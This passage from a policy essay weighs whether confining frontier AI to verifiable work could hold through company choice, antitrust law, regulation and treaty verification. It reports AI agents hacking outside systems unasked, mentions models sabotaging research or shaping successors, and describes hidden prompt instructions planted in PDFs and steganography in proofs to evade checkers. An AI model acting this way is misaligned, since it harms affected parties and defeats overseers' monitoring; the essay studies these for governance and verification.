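The formula assumes that the restriction can only drive business away. Amodei has long argued that responsible behaviour also attracts people and puts pressure on rivals, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers.

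In the formula, attracting customers would make b negative. The restricted developer's permitted business would have to grow enough to replace everything it gave up, which requires

$$b = -\frac{f}{1-f}$$

With f at 0.4, permitted business would have to grow by two-thirds. A reputation for reliability could bring some of that growth, since a bank replacing old software might prefer a developer that sells only checked code. But the bank could also buy checked code from an unrestricted developer, so the restriction itself would give the bank little reason to switch.

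Hiring is the stronger part of the argument. A few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a developer, and some would take less money to work somewhere they trusted. Others would leave because much of the most interesting research would be off limits to the company's AI. Amodei's evidence is also an account of his own company, and he gives no figures.

Even if rivals admired the policy, copying it would be expensive. Suppose two developers each have revenue of 100, and one adopts the restriction and loses 55 to the other, leaving them with 45 and 155. If the second then adopts it too, customers have no reason to prefer either, and each ends up with 60, so copying the policy costs the second developer 95. A safety test or a published risk report costs far less, which is probably why practices like those have spread.

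In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that good intentions can withstand this sort of pressure. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei replies to such critics that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports him, though the revenue at stake there was small. Karpf could point out that Anthropic removed a promise to pause from its safety policy in the same month.

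### Using up a lead

Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes two ways a single developer can hold back. It can "burn a lead", slowing down only as much as it can without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it.

A developer that adopted the restriction could keep training new models, so it could stay competitive for a while. But it would lose AI's help in choosing experiments, and its lead would shrink. In the earlier example of two developers, a six-month lead would last two years if the rival's advantage stayed steady, and less than a year and a half if that advantage grew. After that, the developer would have to abandon the restriction or fall behind.

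Carlsmith sees reasons to drop out of the race anyway. A company might refuse to risk destroying humanity even if someone else will take the same risk, or it might want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It could still publish safety research that others can use. But he acknowledges that the developers who stay in the race go on creating the same danger.

How much one developer's example matters depends on what its rivals want. In the earlier model of two states, each did better by using AI whatever the other did. Carlsmith argues that racing to build superintelligent AI may be different, because a racer is also risking its own destruction. He imagines a 50% chance of human extinction if one's own side builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither side rushes. His example concerns countries, but it works for companies too. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future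 led by the developer 100, one led by its rival 50 and a shared one 75:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **Developer rushes and gets there first** | 50 | 50 |

The developer does better by matching what its rival does, whether that is rushing or holding back. A company that shows it is willing to hold back can therefore change its rival's behavior, so restraint that looks futile at first may succeed. But this depends on how dangerous the players think AI is. A developer that put the risk at 10% if it rushed and 2% if nobody did would score 90 by rushing and 73.5 by holding back with its rival, so it would rush whatever its rival did. One company's restraint can reassure a rival that is already frightened, but a confident rival would keep rushing and gain customers.

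The restriction is also a weaker signal than a halt to development, because a restricted developer could keep training more capable models privately, and a rival would have to trust that it wasn't using them for strategy or research.

Anthropic may be the developer best placed to hold the restriction alone. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. After the listing, a company controlled by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will be able to elect most of the board. Under these arrangements, shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to maximise profit.

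Yet the same filing gives little sign that Anthropic would act alone on anything this costly. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow the pace of AI only if the whole industry does. He also takes the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reads the filing as including a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The restriction would forbid much of that plan.

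## Whether industry norms or national law could hold it

If every frontier developer refused the same work, none would lose customers to the others, but the more developers obeyed the rule, the more one could earn by breaking it. Suppose six developers each have revenue of 100, and assume as before that forbidden work brings in 40 and that a quarter of the remaining business goes to whoever still offers everything. If all six obey, each is left with 60. If only five obey, each of them falls to 45, and the sixth could rise to 375 by taking all the business they lose. In practice its gain would be smaller, because some of those customers would go elsewhere and it might not have enough computers to serve the rest.

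To survive that, a norm needs a line that everyone recognises, a way to see when a company crosses it, and a penalty for crossing it. A law needs the same things, but the state can impose the penalty. The strict version of the restriction sets a better line because outsiders can rerun its checks. Under the loose version, two honest companies could disagree about whether a lawyer's review was good enough, and each could accuse the other of cheating.

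### What developers have agreed so far

The agreements developers made in 2026 concern the pace of AI development and the safety controls around it. None limits the kinds of work AI may do. They are therefore evidence about whether these rivals can bind themselves at all, but only indirect evidence about confining AI to verifiable work.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July request to the US government for tools to pace AI development. The statement calls for an international effort and notes that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now. The statement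 contains no commitments that a signatory could break.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He had two worries. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
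2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

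Embedded evaluators could help enforce the restriction too, because they could see how a developer uses AI on its own strategy and research. Suppose one internal session in 1,000 is forbidden work. Evaluators who read 3,000 sessions chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per session, the reading would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. But a manager who wanted advice could ask another company's model at home, and the sample would not include those sessions. The evaluators would also learn little about what customers do with the answers they buy.

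The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

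The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a reason to doubt the inner layers in particular, because an internal team can find a problem but be unable to make anyone act on it.

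| Arrangement | Line | Who would see a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's own safety commitments | Outsiders working inside the company | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Four layers of control | Auditors and a board committee | Bad publicity |

The evaluators and auditors would make breaches easier to detect, but bad publicity is a weak penalty. It might persuade a company to hire an auditor, but probably not to give up 40% of its revenue.

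### Whether rivals may agree not to sell something

Developers that tried to add a stronger penalty would face obstacles under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

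An agreement to confine AI to verifiable work would probably be easier to challenge than the pause in development that Felstead discusses. A pause would hold back products that don't exist yet, but under this agreement developers would stop selling legal and strategic advice that customers already buy, and those customers could say exactly what they had lost.

A court is also unlikely to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but says a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

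The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor fall in between. They would be easier to defend than a pact, although one company's failed test could still stop another's sales. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for defectors, also prove that an illegal agreement exists. The restriction has the same problem, because a norm with a clear line, inspections and a real penalty is much more likely than a vague one to hold, but also to end up in court.

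*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even a groundless fear of prosecution can deter companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. A Lawfare article suggests that worry about regulators may have been the reason.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

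*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based almost entirely on public evidence, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' approving replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one, and his policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

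*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Under that view of the law, a developer may adopt the restriction alone, but that is when the restriction costs it the most.

The plaintiffs may well lose. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything, and subscribers may struggle to show how much better their chatbots would otherwise have been. A pact to adopt the restriction would be clearer evidence of an agreement. If 10 million subscribers each lost $5 a month of value because their AI stopped giving legal and business advice, the loss would be $600m a year, and triple damages would bring it to $1.8bn.

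### The case for an exemption

Developers want the government to remove this risk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. As the headline shows, the administration sees this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

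Antitrust experts are less hostile, but most still oppose a formal exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed a panel of them, and most preferred guidance from the agencies to an exemption. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies have the right or the expertise to weigh lost competition against other kinds of benefits, such as safety. The second objection is serious for the restriction because none of its benefits are competitive.

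The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the FTC and the Justice Department for clear safe harbours for companies that work together on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbour for sharing information about dangerous models would be useful, but it would not necessarily cover an agreement to stop selling something. The department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, has said he wants America to be an AI giant without companies breaking the rules on collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

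Antitrust guidance would also give companies limited reassurance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI engineers could forbid them to build unsafe AI, since courts have sometimes been more lenient with standards that such bodies set for their members. The standard would have a plausible claim to the rule of reason if it corrected a market failure and did not directly affect price or output. An engineers' rule against selling forbidden work would probably fail the second condition. A bar association rule against relying on AI analysis that lawyers can't check would have a better chance, because it would regulate how members do their own work. It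 would also put the duty on the people who know what they are relying on, which a developer usually doesn't know. But this approach would cover only licensed professions, and managers, generals and ministers have no equivalent body.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that imposes the restriction. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring.

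### A cap on the models that build AI

The nearest thing to a legal limit on use comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four tentative options in August:

| Option | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Pause | No improvement in frontier models for a time, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers |
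| Computing quotas | Perhaps 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the company publishes |
| Cap on AI research | No model may help with AI research until, say, nine months after it finished training |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors keep each company below a set level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month |

Like the restriction, the cap on AI research lets a company own a powerful model while forbidding one use of it. The cap is meant to lengthen the period in which AI takes over AI research, and to delay the point at which a model can sabotage that research or shape its successor to suit itself. But the cap depends on a model's age and bars the model from all AI research, including writing code that engineers could easily test. The restriction would let even the newest model write that code, but not choose the experiments.

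Going by the TasteVal trend, a nine-month-old model would be well behind the best human expert at choosing experiments. A nine-month cap would therefore remove most of AI's present advantage in research taste, and no one would have to decide whether each suggestion was checkable. But it would also take away nine months of progress in ordinary research programming, which restricting AI to verifiable work would preserve.

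Someone would still have to inspect the company. In describing the risk limit, Lifland and colleagues say that auditors must be able to tell which interactions involve automating AI research, and enforcing the cap would require the same ability. Auditors would have to see all the company's models, including unreleased ones, and the records of how staff and automated agents use them. Finding out which model answered a request and when it finished training is fairly simple if the company keeps honest records. It is harder to decide whether a request to speed up some code is AI research or routine maintenance.

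The restriction would be harder to audit than the AI Futures proposals, because auditors would also need to know who relied on each answer and whether anyone had checked it, in law, management and strategy as well as AI research. The proposals cover a handful of companies, while the restriction would also bind all of their customers.

The quotas would also conflict with the restriction. They reserve 70% of computing power for customers and leave only 5% for anything other than customers and published safety work. A developer that had just turned away 40% of its business might struggle to find enough customers to use that 70%.

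### What governments can already do

The EU's AI Act comes closest to sorting AI by the work it does. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring and managing workers, deciding who gets credit, grading students, policing, and helping judges interpret facts and law. Companies may still sell AI for these uses if they manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, though the EU has delayed these requirements. A seller can also decide that its product is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task.

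The EU's AI Act shows that a legislature can write a list of uses into law. But it classifies uses by whether a mistake could hurt someone, rather than by whether anyone could detect the mistake. For example, it lets a judge take advice from an AI system as long as a person oversees it, even though human oversight is a soft check.

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of global turnover, whichever is greater, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The Act contains no rule like the restriction, but its fines give an idea of the largest penalty a government has been willing to set for the makers of these models.

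Suppose the EU adopted the restriction with the same ceiling. Let e be the share of a developer's revenue that comes from Europe, f the share of revenue that comes from forbidden work, m the profit margin, and p the chance of a fine in any year. The most the developer can expect to pay is 3% of revenue times p. It deters a breach only if

$$p > \frac{m\,f\,e}{0.03}$$

With a margin of 30%, f at 0.4 and a fifth of revenue from Europe, p would have to be above 80%. With f at 0.62, the earlier estimate for the strict version, p would have to be above 124%, so breaking the rule would be cheaper than obeying it even if the company were certain to be fined. The margin and the European share are guesses, but a fine designed for poor record-keeping is clearly too small to enforce a rule that removes a large part of a company's business.

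Losing market access is a much stronger threat. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission can impose this too. A developer that obeys keeps a share 1 − f of its European business, while one that cheats keeps all of it unless the Commission catches it and shuts it out. If the exclusion lasts as long as the cheating did, a developer earns more by obeying whenever p, the chance of being caught, is greater than f, which is 40% in this example.

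The United States has already used a threat of that kind. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Nolan reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

The government did this without a new law. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now runs the equivalent of a licensing system, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

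Washington can act quickly and severely against AI companies, but it has not shown that it can separate verifiable work from other work, as the restriction requires. The June order withdrew whole models, including their use for proofs and tested code, and companies can't easily follow a standard that the government keeps secret. A future government might add the restriction to export licences, which can limit how foreign buyers use a product, but American customers could still ask for any advice they liked. An administration that punished Anthropic for refusing military work also seems unlikely to forbid the use of AI in strategy.

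Congress has three major proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
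- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three regulate models and the companies that make them, not which work customers may give the models. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could help with a later restriction, since they would be able to see how companies use their own models. Its liability rule would help less, because it would cover a model that hacks a hospital but probably not a company that overpaid for a rival on an AI's advice.

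### What bans in particular fields have achieved

Several professions and states already bar AI or unlicensed people from certain kinds of work. These rules are narrower than a rule confining frontier AI to verifiable work, and most are meant to protect clients or courts from bad work rather than from a misaligned system. They still show what happens when a rule depends on the kind of work.

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, and have struggled for decades to apply this rule to software. In January 1999 a federal court barred the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms. Within months the state legislature exempted such programs if they clearly stated that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban. Legislators evidently cared more about customers who wanted a cheap will than about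 lawyers who wanted the rule.

Regulators have found it easier to punish companies for how they advertise a chatbot than for the advice it gives. DoNotPay promoted its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and in 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000. The FTC objected that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. Because the FTC was enforcing the law on deceptive claims, not the ban on unlicensed legal practice, a company that gave the same advice but promised less would have been in a stronger position.

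Nevada and Illinois restricted AI therapy in 2025. The Illinois law forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The first responses were mixed. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of one app, Ash, had blocked users in Illinois, while another, Earkick, had changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The new description may have changed the product's legal position more than its conversations. Complaints and fines would also be a poor measure of compliance, because someone who tells a general chatbot about their depression has no reason to report it. A manager who asks an AI for advice and likes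 the answer would have similarly little reason to do so.

Courts have mostly asked for checks instead of banning AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked whatever it wrote. Other judges followed with their own rules. The loose version of the restriction would require something similar, and courts are better placed than most enforcers to apply it because they see every filing, opponents have a strong motive to find mistakes, and judges can fine lawyers. Even so, Charlotin's database of AI-fabricated material roughly tripled in the ten months to October 2026. Lawyers were also using AI far more and judges were looking harder, so the increase doesn't show that the rules failed, but thousands of people still filed work without making even the basic check of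 whether a case exists.

The best measurement of compliance comes from academic peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning barred some reviewers from using language models at all. It then hid instructions in the papers' PDF files, unnoticeable to a person, that told a language model to include particular phrases in its review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference reports that it caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban but wrote 795 reviews with AI, about 1% of all reviews. As punishment, it rejected 497 papers they had submitted.

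Hundreds of reviewers broke this rule, even though it had everything a norm needs. They knew what they had agreed to, the organisers had a way to catch them, and a rejected paper is a painful loss for a researcher. The true number must be higher, because the trap caught only people who gave the file to a model and kept the telltale phrases. The share of reviewers under the ban who broke it must also be higher than 1%, because many of the conference's reviews came from people who were allowed to use AI.

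AI-written reviews seem to be much more common where the rules are looser. The International Conference on Learning Representations let reviewers for its 2026 meeting use AI if they disclosed it. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. The whole difference between 21% and 1% can't be credited to the ban, because the 21% comes from running a detector on every review, while the 1% counts only people who fell into a trap.

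The trap worked because the organisers supplied the document that reviewers were likely to paste into a model, whereas a regulator doesn't supply the spreadsheet that a company uses to value a rival. A regulator could still test developers by opening ordinary accounts and asking for forbidden work, much as inspectors send teenagers into shops to try to buy alcohol. If a developer refused all of 300 randomly chosen requests, the regulator could be 95% confident that the developer answered fewer than about 1% of requests like those. This would catch a developer that had quietly stopped enforcing the rule, but not a buyer who asks for twenty permitted spreadsheets and lets the AI's presentation of them decide the price.

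## Whether an international agreement could be verified

A national regulator can search a company's records and fine it, but no authority can do that to the United States or China. In the earlier model of two rival states, a state that gave up AI advice while its rival kept it got the worst result. Neither state would therefore accept a treaty imposing the restriction without a way to check whether the other was complying. Researchers have proposed many ways to verify compliance with AI treaties. Nearly all of them start from the specialised chips that AI runs on, because these are expensive and only a few companies can make them.

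### From counting chips to reading answers

To find out whether a foreign ministry is using frontier AI to plan its trade talks, an inspector would have to find the country's AI chips, measure how much power they use, get inside the data centres, tell whether the chips are training a model or running one, and learn what people use the answers for.

Counting new chips is the easiest part of verification. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips. Three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those factories could track each chip to the data centre that installs it.

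Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, though it has looked only for large sites. Even a complete count would show how much AI a country could run but not what it was using it for.

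Large data centres are conspicuous because they use so much power and have to get rid of so much heat. The table measures them in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick:

| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
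| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

One automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records have similar limits, and inspectors need the power company's help to get them. A steady 10 MW load stands out, but cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and large hospital campuses also use that much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

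Inside a data centre, inspectors could compare the chips with the declared list and install cameras and meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the human sources fairly soon, although a loyal team may keep a secret. The technical sources could eventually give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers improve them substantially.

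Some of the equipment already exists as a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that passes. The inspector keeps only the fingerprints, but can later choose some of them and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which examines it without showing it to the inspector. If the operator altered the data, its fingerprint would no longer match. The design assumes that someone also guards the building so that no data leaves by another route.

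Telling training from inference is less reliable. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange huge amounts of data, while inference can run on small groups of chips that rarely communicate. Software can use these patterns to guess which is happening, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the guesses get worse when a developer spreads training across several providers. A training run can also include a lot of inference, because developers train models on text that the models generate. The distinction matters less for the restriction than for most proposed treaties, because the restriction allows training. An inspector would use it only to identify which chips might be answering questions.

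The inspector still has to find out what the answers are for, which most published schemes don't cover. When a model writes a legal memo, its chips do the same kind of calculation for each token as when it writes a program. Power meters and measures of chip activity might show that a model produced 5,000 tokens, but not whether they were legal arguments or code.

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight schemes into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to kill switches. None of these categories is aimed at what people do with a model's answers. The closest are rules that require users to get licences or require cloud companies to identify their customers, which show who is using AI but not what they are using it for. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave it to others to judge whether a workload complies.

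Baker and colleagues propose the most far-reaching methods, which could cover any rule based on a measurable property of prompts and outputs, such as a requirement to filter out certain requests. But they concentrate on activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. For smaller uses, they think only the chips' own security features and the network taps might work. Whistleblowers would be unreliable because so few people need to know about them.

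### What it would take to inspect use

An inspector could re-run a sample of a country's AI requests. The operator would declare which model produced each output and from what prompt, and the inspector would repeat the calculation and compare the results. This has been difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an operator could blame a mismatch on noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports a way to predict the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip by simulating every rounding decision on an ordinary processor, so that each declaration either passes or fails. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which works despite the noise, but its experiments left out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one.

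Checking a fairly small random sample of records would be enough to detect misreporting, just as evaluators would need to read only a sample of a company's internal sessions. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1% of records, regardless of the total number of records.

However, re-running a request shows only that the record is accurate. Someone has to read the request to tell whether it was permitted. Suppose a ministry makes 10,000 requests a week, and one of them is for forbidden advice. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 52 forbidden requests in a year, inspectors would have to read about 29,000 of the ministry's 520,000 requests. No foreign ministry would show a rival that much of its work, even if it had never broken the rule.

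Instead, a classifier inside tamper-proof hardware could read every request and answer and send out only the number of suspected violations. Both countries would have to trust that hardware, but a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single method for finding hidden flaws in chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The classifier would also need to be kept secret, because a state that had a copy could practise rewording forbidden requests until they passed. But a state is unlikely to install a rival's secret program in its own data centres.

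False alarms would be a problem even if the hardware were perfect. Suppose a country makes a billion requests a day and obeys the treaty completely. A classifier that wrongly flagged one request in 10,000 would report 100,000 violations a day. The rival couldn't tell these from real violations without reading the requests, which would expose the secrets the hardware was meant to protect. The two sides could agree to ignore the expected number of false alarms, but then the ministry's 52 requests would be hidden among 36.5 million other reports a year.

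The last possibility is to let nothing leave a data centre without a machine-checkable certificate. A model could send out a proof, or a program with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a checker at the exit would block everything else. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would be a natural place for the checker because it would sit on every cable. An inspector would need to confirm only that the right checker was running. Companies might be able to keep their programs secret with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

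Someone would still have to read the specifications, because a ministry could otherwise get a memo by asking for a program that prints it. Companies would therefore have to reveal what they had asked for, which may be as sensitive as the program.

A proof can also carry a hidden message in details that don't affect whether it is valid. If a proof has 1,000 variable names and each has two possible spellings, the spellings can hold 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, which is enough to tell a negotiator what to concede. Software could remove most of this variation by rewriting every proof in a standard form, much as Cankaya's device rewrites the optional parts of network messages.

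With certificates, inspectors could check mechanically whether an output is allowed, which they can't do by re-running the computation or using a classifier. But certificates suit only the strict version of the restriction, under which a lawyer could no longer get a contract summary from a monitored data centre, even if they planned to check it against the contract. Certificates also wouldn't cover chips that inspectors hadn't found.

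### A draft treaty that limits training

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty avoids most of these difficulties by leaving use alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted it at MIRI in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades. The main limits depend on the total number of operations used to train a model:

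| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Further training of existing models has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would lead toward superintelligence, with exceptions for AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would run the agreement together at first, and each would have a veto.

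This treaty would let people keep using today's models for almost anything. The ministry could keep its AI adviser, but nobody could train a much better one. The restriction would instead let developers train whatever models they liked and bar the ministry from asking those models for advice.

Scher and colleagues would limit training to prevent dangerous systems from being built. Training is also much easier to detect. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would take just over two days. Anyone who wants to break the limit quickly therefore needs a large cluster, which inspectors have some chance of finding.

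Writing a memo takes far less computing than training a model. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, a memo that requires a million tokens of work would take 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one five-millionth of the treaty's limit for training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough for an open-weight model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A ministry could run its AI adviser on them without coming under the treaty's monitoring.

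Scher and colleagues accept that limits on training won't be enough once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that can substantially automate AI research. Governments would then have to control inference too, which "would require more invasive measures". AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, so a treaty signed now might soon need the controls on inference that the draft leaves out.

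The draft agreement's method of enforcing its ban on research could also help enforce a restriction to verifiable work. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Those people would also know if a developer was letting AI direct its AI research. The method would not work for law or management, since the United States alone has 11 million managers.

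### Lessons from arms control

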